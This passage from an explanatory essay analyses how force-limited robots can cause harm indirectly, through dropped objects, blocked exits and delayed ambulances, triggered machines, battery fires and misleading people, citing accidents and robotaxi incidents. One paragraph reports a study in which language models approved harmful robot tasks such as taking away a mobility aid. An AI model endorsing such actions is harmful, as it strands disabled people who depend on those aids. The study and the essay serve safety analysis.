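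Stopping the robot can even cause an object to fall, if the gripper needs power to hold it. Doosan Robotics lists the risk of objects falling from the tool because of a poor grip or a sudden loss of power. A designer can address power loss with a gripper that stays closed without power, but the robot can still drop an object if it is commanded to open the gripper.

Capping a robot arm's upward force at 50 N would limit its load to about 5 kg. But a 50 N load would still reach the 40 J threshold after falling 0.8 m, which is slightly above table height.

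Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide* covers the Stretch RE1, a 23 kg wheeled research robot with a telescoping arm. The robot has low-powered motors, settings that restrict speed and force, and joints that can stop when they detect contact. The company still warns that the robot can become very dangerous when it holds a knife, a heavy object or breakable glass, and that it can change its surroundings in dangerous ways, such as by turning on a gas stove.

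The Stretch can also fall down a staircase and injure someone, because its sensors detect a drop but do not stop the wheels. The 23 kg robot would lose 677 J of potential energy on a staircase 3 m high. Any injury from the robot's own body would be direct harm, but the limits on its motors wouldn't prevent it.

### Accidents with objects that robots moved

Documented cases are rare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. A person was caught or crushed in 191 of them and hit in a collision in 134, which together make up 88 per cent. Flying objects struck only 12 people, or 3 per cent, and these were parts or tools that had come off the robot, which is not quite the same as a dropped load.

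These figures suggest that contact is by far the larger danger from ordinary industrial robots, and that limiting force is worth doing. They are weaker evidence about force-limited robots. If a perfect limit had prevented all 325 crushing and collision injuries and changed nothing else, 44 accidents would have remained, and flying objects would have accounted for 27 per cent of them. The study also includes only operators, so it would not count a passer-by injured under a shelf.

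US records look similar. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. Most of the titles describe people being crushed, struck or caught by machinery. The clearest exception is a death on 16 October 2019, when, according to the title, a rejected fibre concrete board struck the employee.

ISHN's *Temp worker killed at Georgia plant; no answers for family* (2019), a trade-press report from nine days later, probably describes the same accident. A 59-year-old temporary worker died at a Georgia factory that makes wall panels and siding. Pallets crushed him, reportedly after a robotic arm had knocked him onto a conveyor belt. If the arm knocked him over, the death was direct harm even though the pallets killed him, because he would not have been on the conveyor without the blow. If the board hit him first, the harm was indirect.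 The two short accounts don't contain enough detail to tell which happened, or any sign that the robot was force-limited.

### Limits on payload, height and place

A payload limit would have to be 1.36 kg or less to keep a blunt object under 40 J after a 3 m fall, which would rule out a lot of useful work. It also wouldn't cover the box and the trolley, which the robot pushes without lifting. A force limit below 19.6 N would stop the robot from pushing this box, but the limit would have to be about 5 N to keep everything the robot could slide off the shelf under 40 J. A payload within the weight limit could also be sharp. A 200 g knife dropped from one metre carries only 2 J, but the 40 J threshold is for blunt objects and doesn't show whether a blade is safe. Hello Robot tells users not to let the Stretch hold sharp objects.

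Another option is to limit how high the robot may lift objects. A one-metre limit keeps any fall to one metre or less, provided the object lands on the floor the robot stands on. Next to a stairwell or on a mezzanine, a box held at knee height could fall several metres. A lifting limit also doesn't address the trolley, which can cause harm without being lifted, on a ramp that descends only half a metre.

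A better rule would cap the energy of anything the robot might move, calculated as its weight times the height it could fall. But the robot would then need the weight of objects it has never lifted and the distance they would fall from places it may not be able to see. This rule would be harder to test than a force limit, which can be checked with a force gauge.

No-go zones near edges need a map of the room, but they would cover the box on the shelf. Hello Robot tells users to keep the Stretch at least three metres from ledges, kerbs and stairs, mainly so that it won't topple. DROPS advises planners to work out a "cone of exposure", the space into which an object might fall, allowing for its shape, the wind and anything it could bounce off. Keeping people out of that space works well under a crane but badly for the trolley, which would roll about 33 m, including the ramp, at a rolling resistance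 of 0.015. A zone around edges would also miss the leaning sheets, which can stand in the middle of an otherwise safe room.

Another approach is to rely on the robot's software to recognise these situations, but current systems are not good at it. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each of the 97 simulated tasks contained a hazard. In one, the robot had to put a coffee can on a plate with a bottle resting on the can. In others, it could complete the task by leaving an object badly supported or too close to the edge of a shelf.

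The models completed the task in 34 per cent of runs, but 71 per cent of those successes broke the task's safety condition. In tasks where the condition concerned how the robot left things at the end, 84 per cent of successes broke it. A general instruction to be safe made almost no difference, and spelling out the hazard reduced the share of all runs that were both successful and safe from 9.8 to 5.9 per cent. The results show that a model can do what it was asked and still leave an object where it could fall. They don't measure how often a robot would knock things over in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers built every scene around a hazard. The violations were mostly toppled or misplaced objects, and none involved injuries.

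An object may also fall long after the robot releases it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes semantic safety, which concerns hazards that depend on what things are and mean as well as on geometry and force, and notes that the harm often follows long after the mistake. A bottle left half over the edge of a shelf may stay there until somebody slams a door the next day, when the robot could already be switched off.

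The dropped-object trade mostly secures the objects instead. DROPS recommends that equipment installed at height should, wherever possible, have a built-in second device that stops its main fixing from loosening. Where that isn't possible, or where something might hit the equipment or work it loose, DROPS recommends a wire, chain or net to hold it if the fixing fails. In a robot's workplace, the equivalents would be lips on shelves, straps around stacks and chocks under trolley wheels. These protect people whether a robot, a forklift or a colleague pushes the object, but a robot limited to 50 N can still pull out a chock, and someone has to fit these protections everywhere the robot goes. DROPS also warns that protective mats, covers and nets can fall too.

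## Blocking exits and delaying rescue

A robot standing still in a doorway can cause a death by blocking someone who needs to get out or a rescuer who needs to get in, even though it does no work and releases no stored energy.

### Moving a stopped robot

Suppose a 60 kg robot has stopped with its wheels locked, and the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor is 0.6. To slide it out of the way, somebody has to push with 0.6 × 60 × 9.81, or 353 N. That is more than two and a half times the 133 N limit that the US National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code sets on the force needed to start a new hinged exit door swinging.

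If the robot rests against the outside of a door that opens outwards, halfway between the hinge and the handle, leverage halves the force needed to slide the robot by pushing at the handle, but that is still 177 N. A tall robot may also tip before it slides. If its base is 0.5 m across and its weight is centred, a force of 147 N at a height of one metre will topple it across the doorway.

Most of this resistance comes from the brakes. With its wheels free and a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.015, the same robot would move under a push of 9 N.

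A limit on motor force makes no difference here because the motors aren't running, but a limit on weight helps. A 10 kg robot, the heaviest that Class I allows, resists with only 59 N when its wheels are locked, so most people could push it aside.

### The protective stop as a hazard

When a robot is blocking the way out, its position is the danger, and a protective stop keeps it there.

The force limit can even cause the blockage. For example, a robot may be rolling through a doorway as people start to leave a smoky room. Someone bumps it while squeezing past, the contact trips the limit, and the robot halts and locks its wheels. Without the bump, it would have cleared the door a few seconds later. If she then pushes it with 353 N, the safety margin against a 50 N limit falls to about −6, but the robot has already stopped and has no other response. The margin returns to 1 once she gives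 up and stands a metre away, even though she is coughing and the robot is still in the doorway.

The SARA shield has the same weakness, because its proof places no condition on whether the robot stops somewhere people need to walk.

One remedy is a release that lets anyone free the wheels by hand, but on a slope a freed 60 kg robot could roll away like the trolley on the ramp. Another is to have the robot drive out of the escape route when the fire alarm sounds, but this requires power, a map and sensors that work in smoke. The robot would also have to move among people who are running, and the SARA proof doesn't cover anything faster than a brisk walk.

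A rule against robots waiting in doorways and corridors is simpler and covers most ordinary parking, but it can't cover a robot that breaks down on its way through.

### How a narrowed door uses up escape time

Fire engineers calculate the safety margin for an evacuation by subtracting the required safe egress time from the available safe egress time. The available time runs from the start of the fire until smoke, heat or toxic gas makes escape impossible. The required time is how long people need to get out, including the time for the alarm to sound and for people to react, walk and queue.

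A hypothetical hall has 300 people and two doors, each 1.2 m wide, and the available time is 300 seconds. The alarm sounds after 30 seconds, people take another 60 to react, and the first of them reach the doors 10 seconds later. A standard hand calculation subtracts 0.15 m from each side of a doorway, because people keep clear of the frame, and assumes that 1.3 people a second pass through each remaining metre. Each door then has an effective width of 0.9 m and lets through 1.17 people a second. If half the crowd uses each door, the queues clear in 128 seconds. The required time is 228 seconds, which leaves a margin of 72 seconds.

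If a robot 0.5 m wide stops against one side of one door, it leaves a gap of 0.7 m. The effective width is then 0.4 m, which lets 0.52 people through per second. The robot takes up 42 per cent of the doorway but reduces the flow by 56 per cent. The 150 people at that door now need 288 seconds to get through, and the required time rises to 388 seconds. When the available time runs out, 46 of them are still inside.

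If the crowd split between the two doors in the best proportion from the start, the hall would empty in 278 seconds, with 22 to spare. That is optimistic, because people tend to leave by the door they came in through, and those at the back can't see what is holding up the queue. A wheelchair user might not fit through the narrowed door, since the gap is smaller than the 815 mm that US accessibility standards require.

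### The Cruise case of 2023

Most documented cases of robots blocking rescuers involve driverless taxis. These taxis are not force-limited and can also kill by hitting people, but a limit on force would not have stopped a parked taxi from blocking the way.

In the best-known case, a San Francisco city bus struck a 69-year-old man on 14 August 2023. The ambulance crew reported that two stationary Cruise taxis initially kept them from leaving, and wrote that the delay, however small, had contributed to a poor outcome. The man died about 30 minutes after reaching hospital, according to SFist (2023).

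According to Gizmodo, Cruise said that only 90 seconds passed between the crew putting the patient on a stretcher and the ambulance leaving. The company maintained that its cars had yielded correctly, though it also said that one had waited for a green light before clearing the area. In September the fire chief and the city's transport agency said in a joint statement that the chief had not attributed the death to Cruise.

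The evidence therefore supports a short delay at most. The claim that the delay harmed the patient is based on the crew's report, but the joint statement doesn't show that it was harmless. OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) classifies the case as a realised harm in which the cars "directly led to injury and death". That goes well beyond the evidence, since the bus caused the injuries.

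Other accusations have proved false. After a San Francisco shooting that wounded nine people, a 13-second video seemed to show a robotaxi obstructing the emergency services. NBC New York reports that police later said the car had not delayed anyone's arrival or departure.

It is rarely possible to prove that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner, but many delays together very likely have some effect on survival. In cardiac arrest, a common estimate is that each minute without resuscitation and defibrillation lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10 per cent.

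Even a brief blockage can be hard to clear when the car has no driver. The City and County of San Francisco's slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (August 2023) argue that eye contact, gestures and speaking to a driver in person work much faster than substitutes such as customer service and a remote adviser.

### The San Francisco power cut of 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the fleet at only about 1,000 cars, so the larger figure may be a count of stalls rather than cars, or the smaller one may be too low.) At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance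 for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

This long delay is confirmed, but SFCTA does not report the patient's outcome, so readers cannot tell from its account whether the delay harmed or killed the patient.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stalls. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

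A small increase in demand can produce a very long queue in such a system. If a company's staff could answer 50 requests a minute, for example, cars would hardly wait when 40 requests arrived each minute. At 100 a minute, the backlog would grow by 50 every minute, and a car that sent a request 20 minutes into the surge would wait another 20 minutes for an answer. Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to Stanford CIS, so clearing a street could mean restarting particular cars first.

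Pausing to ask for help is a sensible precaution when a single car meets an unusual junction. In San Francisco, however, the event that stopped the cars also started the emergency, so the fleet was most likely to block the road when fire crews needed it. An earthquake could do the same on a larger scale, and a building fire could leave indoor robots in the way by cutting their power.

Waymo suspended its service during the outage and directed its cars to pull over. Afterwards it began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. Its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each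 car.

Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony that police had helped move Waymos at four or more junctions and that one city employee spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. Waymo said that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it wanted them to use it as little as possible. That ability serves the same purpose as a brake release on an indoor robot and has the same drawback, which is that someone has to leave the emergency to use it.

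### Delays and new rules in 2026

The day before the hearing, a Waymo was filmed blocking an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route, and a police officer eventually got into the taxi and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the road. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the local ambulance chief said that his service had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe patients were affected.

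Responders in Austin and San Francisco have since complained that Waymo is getting worse at handling emergencies, as Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports. Texas adopted rules requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In a letter to developers dated 8 July, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases and promised to meet developers by the end of the month.

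Cars that stop less readily create a different danger. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). There is no evidence that the changes after the power cut led to these incidents, but the incidents show why a developer can't solve the problem simply by making the cars keep going.

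Waymo defends its record with crash data, saying its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious injury crashes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) discusses both that claim and the disruption to emergency services. Both can be true, because a patient who dies in an ambulance delayed by a taxi is not included in the taxi's crash statistics.

### Delivery robots and mobility aids

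A smaller robot can trap someone who cannot step around it. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot stood on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. The lights were about to change, and she had to force her chair up beside the robot. She was not hurt, and the university paused its trial of the robots, which were built by Starship Technologies.

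A robot can also delay someone's escape by taking away their wheelchair or cane, even if the route is open. Rolling away an empty 15 kg wheelchair takes about 2 N on a hard floor, and lifting a half-kilogram cane takes about 5 N, a tenth of the Class I limit. If the person can't walk without the aid, how soon they escape depends on when someone comes to help.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues described tasks for a robot in ordinary words, including plainly harmful ones, and asked language models whether each was acceptable and feasible. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a mobility aid away from its user. People who rely on such aids have compared losing one to having a leg broken.

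The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show how current models would answer. The test also measured what models approved in writing, which may differ from what a robot would do under their control. But it identifies a hazard that measuring force and speed cannot reveal. A care robot moving a wheelchair away from a bed makes the same movements whether it is giving the wheelchair's owner the space she asked for or leaving her stranded.

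### Whether blocking a rescue is killing

The robot in Asimov's story released the weight itself. When a robot blocks an exit or a rescue, the fire or the injury does the physical damage, so it is less clear whether the robot kills someone or lets them die.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot provides the best case for saying that a robot blocking the exit during a fire lets the people inside die rather than kills them. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), she argues that an agent brings about a death by starting a fatal sequence of events or keeping it going, and allows a death by letting the sequence run its course or removing an obstacle that was holding it back. The robot did not light the fire and does not feed it. If it was already standing in the doorway when the fire began, it has not done anything new. The people inside need it to move, and a demand that somebody move looks like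 a demand for help.

The reply is that the people in the hall didn't need the robot's help until it blocked their way out. Frances Kamm, another philosopher, observes that someone who is merely left to die loses only the life she would have had through the agent's help. The people in the hall could have left by the door without the robot's help, and they would have lived if it had never existed. A bystander who stays at home during the fire also fails to save them, but he doesn't block their exit. Standing in the doorway is more like standing on a diver's air hose. The man on the hose can cause the diver's death without moving, and nobody would describe stepping off it as a rescue.

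Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) adds a test based on who provided the protection. In his example, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net below. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper. If the firefighter instead moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die, because the aid was his own and had not yet taken effect. A robot that blocks an ambulance is more like the enemy than the firefighter, because someone else sent the ambulance.

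The comparison isn't exact, because the net was already in place and the ambulance has yet to arrive. A defender of the letting-die view can say that the patient had only the prospect of aid, and that the robot failed to make way for it. This distinction seems weak. If someone throws a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer and a bystander catches it in mid-air, the swimmer has also lost only the prospect of aid, but the bystander's act is hard to distinguish morally from pulling the lifebelt out of the swimmer's hands.

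Foot's theory doesn't excuse the blocker either. In her 1967 paper on abortion and double effect, she holds that duties not to interfere with people are generally stricter than duties to aid them. Keeping someone from an open exit is interference, even if smoke kills them. Knowingly blocking a rescue when one could easily move therefore seems to be killing, or about as bad.

A stalled taxi probably has no information that it is delaying a rescue, and a driver whose car breaks down in front of an ambulance is unlucky rather than a killer. It is harder to judge the people who decide how a machine responds to uncertainty. A company that runs a thousand cars, knows that one power cut can stop many of them at once, and has too few people to restart them cannot treat a blocked ambulance as the same kind of bad luck.

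## Setting off other machines and stored energy

A robot that pushes a box off a shelf releases more energy than it supplies, but its force still limits how heavy the box can be. If the robot presses another machine's start button, its force does not limit how much energy that machine releases.

A trigger is an action that releases energy it did not supply. A robot that presses a button with 5 N over 3 mm of travel does 5 × 0.003, or 0.015 J, of work. If the button starts a machine that uses 10 kJ in one cycle, the energy gain could be as high as 10,000 / 0.015, or about 670,000, compared with 37.5 for the box. Most of a machine's energy normally goes into its product and into heat, but if a tenth of it, 1,000 J, reached somebody caught inside, the gain would still be about 67,000.

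Halving the force a robot can exert doesn't reduce the harm it can do by pressing a machine's start button, as long as it can still press the button. A button that takes 5 N to press might start a label printer or a baler. A cap below 5 N would keep the robot from pressing it, but the robot would then be too weak to lift a bag of sugar, or to press a similar stop button if the machine caught someone.

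### Mayer on release

Robert Mayer, a German physician who helped to found thermodynamics, gave an early account of triggers in his 1876 essay "Ueber Auslösung" ("On Release"), which Lucas Pires Ramos translated into Portuguese as *Sobre a Deflagração* (2023). In 1842 Mayer had argued that a cause equals its effect, in the sense that motion and heat turn into each other at a fixed rate. The later essay is about processes that need a push to begin. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen does not react until a spark sets it off, and light pressure from a finger fires a gun. Schaffer also uses the gun as an example of causation by disconnection.

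Mayer writes that in these cases the cause has no quantitative relation to the effect and is usually tiny in comparison. He sees no conflict with his 1842 principle, because "cause" here means something that starts the effect without supplying its energy, as a spark starts an explosion.

An engineer can calculate how much energy a machine or a battery holds and measure how hard someone has to press its switch, so Mayer went too far in concluding that release lies outside mathematics altogether. But neither number can be worked out from the other, so a limit on the force of the press does not limit the energy released.

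### Controls, sensors and networks

A robot can trigger another machine by operating its controls, changing what its sensors detect, or sending it a command over a network.

A force-limited robot with wrong information about where people are could presumably kill someone by restarting another machine. A person made this mistake at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, on 21 September 2026. A robot that presses down on products to pack them had stopped working, and two men went underneath to inspect it. One came out, assumed the other had too, and restarted the machine, which crushed his colleague between its arm and the floor. The colleague died four days later. This is the police's provisional account, as reported in 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), and the police and the labour ministry are still investigating.

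Sometimes it isn't clear what started a machine. Schramm reports in *Police* that a press at a Ford plant in Ohio turned on during routine servicing and killed a worker. Several authorities opened investigations.

The outcome of a small action can also depend on a hidden fault. In April 2025 a technician at Scott Technology, a New Zealand robotics company, was disconnecting and reconnecting wires to troubleshoot a machine that pulls the pelts off sheep carcasses. A carriage moved towards him and fatally crushed his chest against the frame. It travelled at about 30 cm per second, slightly above the limit for a Class I robot. According to Otago Daily Times' *Scott Technology admits failings over Dunedin dad's death in meat processing machine* (2026), the regulator found that outside contractors had fitted a wrongly configured hydraulic valve a week earlier. It called the valve a major factor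 in the death and accepted that the company hadn't known about it. Scott Technology pleaded guilty to a safety charge, partly because it had not started its own procedures for work on live machinery.

A robot can start some machines without touching them by interrupting a light beam. Many machines use such beams to detect arriving goods, but a person's foot can interrupt them too. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, reports that in Nebraska in 1999 a 23-year-old worker's foot tripped a light sensor, and a computer-controlled platform came down and crushed his skull. OSHA's *EMPLOYEE KILLED WHEN CAUGHT IN PALLETIZER* describes a death in 1990 at a machine that stacks goods on pallets. A forklift operator reached in to straighten an empty pallet and tripped the sensor that signals the pallet elevator to rise. The elevator pinned him against the frame.

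Unblocking a light beam can be as dangerous as blocking one. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a 1987 accident in which a worker went in to clear jammed bags of sugar. He moved a crooked bag that had apparently been blocking a light beam, and the machine started, knocked him down and crushed him.

CDC's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* describes another machine stopped by an obstruction, a small ball of cellophane in front of a sensor. The worker left the machine in automatic mode and climbed in. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift*, which seems to describe the same March 1996 death, adds that the computer tried to reset its cycle while he was clearing the sensor. The lift then came down on him.

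Programming a robot to keep out of light beams therefore isn't enough to make it safe around such machines. A robot that has stopped in a beam may be the only thing keeping a machine still, and the machine may start when the robot drives away, perhaps to clear an escape route. The robot can block or leave the beam without exerting any force on the machine, so the work in the energy-gain formula is zero and the gain has no finite value.

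The same is true of a command sent over a network. Delivery robots in hospitals and hotels already call lifts this way, and a factory robot may signal to a press that a part is in place. Such a command works at any distance and can reach many machines at once. The main danger is that the robot may lack the information needed to determine whether starting the machine is safe. The man in Goseong had just been under the machine with his colleague and still misjudged whether it was safe to start. A robot in another room would have even less information, unless sensors at the machine showed whether anyone was inside. None of the accidents above began with a robot's message, so the concern about network commands is based on how the systems work, not on recorded injuries.

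### The Amazon and Ocado accidents

A robot can also release stored energy by breaking whatever contains it. On 5 December 2018, at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, a machine punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent, a strong pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medics treated another 30 at the warehouse (Youn, 2018, *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*). The first emergency call came at 8:50 a.m., and staff were back at work by about 10:30 (Fortune, 2018).

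According to the township, the official investigation found only that "an automated machine" had pierced the can, although headlines blamed a robot. Amazon used the same phrase, according to ITPro, which questioned what it meant. OSHA began a review that could take up to six months, Insurance Journal (2018) reported.

Whatever the machine was, the reports attribute the injuries to fumes and do not mention it touching anyone. Energy gain is a poor measure of this kind of harm because the spray irritates the eyes and lungs chemically, and the dose matters more than the energy that spreads it. It is unclear whether a 50 N limit would have prevented the accident, because the published accounts give neither the force nor the shape of the part that hit the can. The shape matters because a sharp edge can pierce thin metal with far less force than a blunt one.

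The second accident took place at a warehouse in Erith, London, where the online grocer Ocado uses robots that run on a grid. A fire broke out on 16 July 2021, and about 800 staff left before firefighters arrived. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters.

Early press reports blamed a collision between two robots, but Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) noted the next day that the brigade had said the cause was still unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision of three robots and said that nobody was hurt and that the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. This explanation comes from the robots' owner, which had little reason to invent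 a fault in its own system but did not explain how the collision started a fire.

The Erith site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado had to cancel thousands of them. Ocado's Andover warehouse had been a total loss in 2019 after an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. Ocado Group credits the limited damage at Erith partly to measures it adopted after a fire safety review that year. A similar collision could do much more damage in a building without those measures.

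A collision can start a fire by damaging a battery. In The Korea Times' *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges* (2026), the chemist Lee Duck-hwan explains that heat or impact can damage the separator inside a lithium-ion battery. The battery then short-circuits, and the heat can set off a chain reaction called thermal runaway, which may reignite a fire repeatedly. Ocado's statement doesn't mention batteries, so the Erith fire may not have started this way.

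A robot with weak motors can also carry a lot of energy in its battery. During a fire at a Coupang warehouse in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026, firefighters tried to keep the flames away from a floor with hundreds of robots. Together, the robots' batteries held about as much energy as those of 20 electric cars, or 4.3 billion joules at 60 kWh per car. The fire began on another floor and did not spread significantly to the robots, and nobody has reported that a robot started it.

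A month earlier, a fire did reach hundreds of robots at a medical supply warehouse in Tracy, California. It began on the roof, and its cause was still under investigation when KTVU's *Tracy Medline warehouse fire disrupts medical supply chain across western US* (2026) reported on it. The robots fueled the fire, and their burning batteries gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. Firefighters had to use special breathing equipment.

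### Interlocks and guarded controls

The usual protection against an unexpected start is an interlock, a device that prevents a machine from running unless some other part is in a safe position. In the most common form, a fence surrounds the machine and a switch monitors the gate. Opening the gate stops the machine, and while the gate is open, no start command can restart it, whether the command comes from a person, a robot or a software fault.

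WorkSafe New Zealand's *Preventable death triggers call for action on industrial machine safety* (2026) describes a death where this protection was missing. In April 2022 a waste shredder in Gisborne caught and killed a 47-year-old worker. The court found that his employer should have installed a fence with an interlocked gate, which would have cost less than $20,000. The judge fined the company $420,000, ordered it to pay $140,000 in reparations, and called the omission "a serious and elementary breach". WorkSafe says that training and procedures matter but that guards must come first.

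An interlock protects only the openings that have one. The soft drink palletizer had interlocks on all its gates except the opening the worker used. A closed gate also doesn't prove that nobody is inside. For maintenance, factories therefore use lockout, in which everyone who enters the machine first puts a personal padlock on its power switch and keeps the key. Properly used, these padlocks would have kept the Goseong robot from restarting until the second man had come out and removed his.

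Guarded controls make it harder to start a machine by mistake. A raised collar around a button keeps an elbow or a gripper from pressing it accidentally, and a key switch limits who can start the machine. Some presses have a two-hand control, which works only while the operator holds down two buttons set well apart. This keeps the operator's hands out of the press but doesn't protect anyone else's. If a robot operates the buttons, the control no longer ensures that anyone's hands are clear, so the press needs a sensor or a fence to protect them.

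### Limits on what a robot may command

To block unwanted messages, which a fence can't stop, an engineer can separate the robot's network from the one that controls the machines. A gateway between the two then passes only messages on an approved list. For instance, a hospital robot might be able to call a lift but not change how the lift's doors close.

It is safer still if the robot can only request a start and the other machine's controller makes the final check. The robot signals that a part is in place, and the press runs only if its own gates are closed and its sensors find the area clear. A mistaken request does nothing as long as those checks work. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers a related question, "span of control", which is the part of an installation that a given control device affects.

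Stopping a machine is usually safer than starting one, but switching off an extractor fan can let fumes build up, and switching off a pump can flood a pit where people are working. A rule that lets robots stop any machine and start none could therefore cause harm, so someone has to list what robots may do to each machine. Even a careful list assumes that each machine responds as its designers intended, which the machine at Scott Technology did not.

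All these measures protect the machine that a robot might set off, or control the messages that reach it. They would work in much the same way if the robot could push with 500 N instead of 50 N. If the limit were lowered from 50 N to 10 N, the robot could still press the 5 N button, step into a light beam and send a command. A force limit does help a little, because a weak robot is less likely to break through a fence or smash the cover over a switch.

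A robot's manufacturer can't supply most of this protection, because it is part of equipment that other people own. Factories at least have safety engineers and inspectors. Among home appliances, microwave ovens have door interlocks, but some older gas hobs release unlit gas for as long as the knob is open. Hello Robot lists turning on a stove as a hazard of its low-powered Stretch robot.

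## Giving people misleading information

If a robot wrongly tells an electrician that the power is off, she may reach for a live wire and be injured by the mains electricity. The robot applies no force to her and starts no machine. Lowering its force limit to zero would not prevent the injury, because the robot could still give her the wrong information without moving.

Misinformation is the most indirect way a robot can harm someone. If a person is injured after acting on it, the manufacturer can argue that she chose to act, a defence it wouldn't have if the robot had dropped a crate on her. The strength of this defence depends partly on why people believe robots.

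### Statements, signals, silence and authority

False information can be dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told people who were leaving to return to their desks (Wagner, 2021, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*). A robot that repeats an outdated message can do as much damage as one designed to deceive.

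Robots can also mislead without words. If a robot rolls briskly down a corridor with one arm pointing ahead, people will assume that the corridor leads to an exit. A driverless car that slows near a crossing may make a pedestrian think it is stopping for her. People cannot tell from a machine's green lamp whether the machine is safe or the lamp is faulty.

Silence is harder to classify because its effect depends on whether people rely on the robot's warnings. If they don't, silence seems to leave them no worse off than having no robot. *See Something, Say Something* (2026) describes a mobile robot that looks for hazards and warns bystanders, and reports 82 per cent trust and 85 per cent understanding among test users, who watched but did not have to act. Someone who has heard such a robot warn about every wet floor for a month can reasonably take its silence to mean that the floor is dry.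 Warning about everything would not solve this, because people learn to ignore false alarms. According to Wagner, many people already do nothing when they hear a fire alarm.

People are more likely to act on what a robot tells them, true or false, if it seems authoritative. Flashing lights and an official-looking label make a robot seem authoritative in an evacuation, whether or not its directions lead to an exit.

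### The 2016 evacuation experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this by staging a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know what the study was about, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first entered the wrong room and circled it twice.

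The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. It was not pointing to the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs over it.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. Other accounts give different totals. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room. If those two count as not following, 26 out of 28 people (93 per cent) followed the robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute counts 42 volunteers, which seems to include smaller tests of other failures. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 left by the marked exit.

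In one variation, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down. In another, it made an obvious mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. The volunteers began to question it then, but some still followed its directions.

The main result is striking, but the sample was small and the volunteers knew they were in some kind of experiment. The smoke was also in the hallway they had entered through, which gave them a reason to go the other way. The study had no comparison group that met the same smoke without a robot, so it is hard to say how many would have gone to the back exit anyway. The result involving the dark room is harder to explain in these ways. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure.

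### Later experiments

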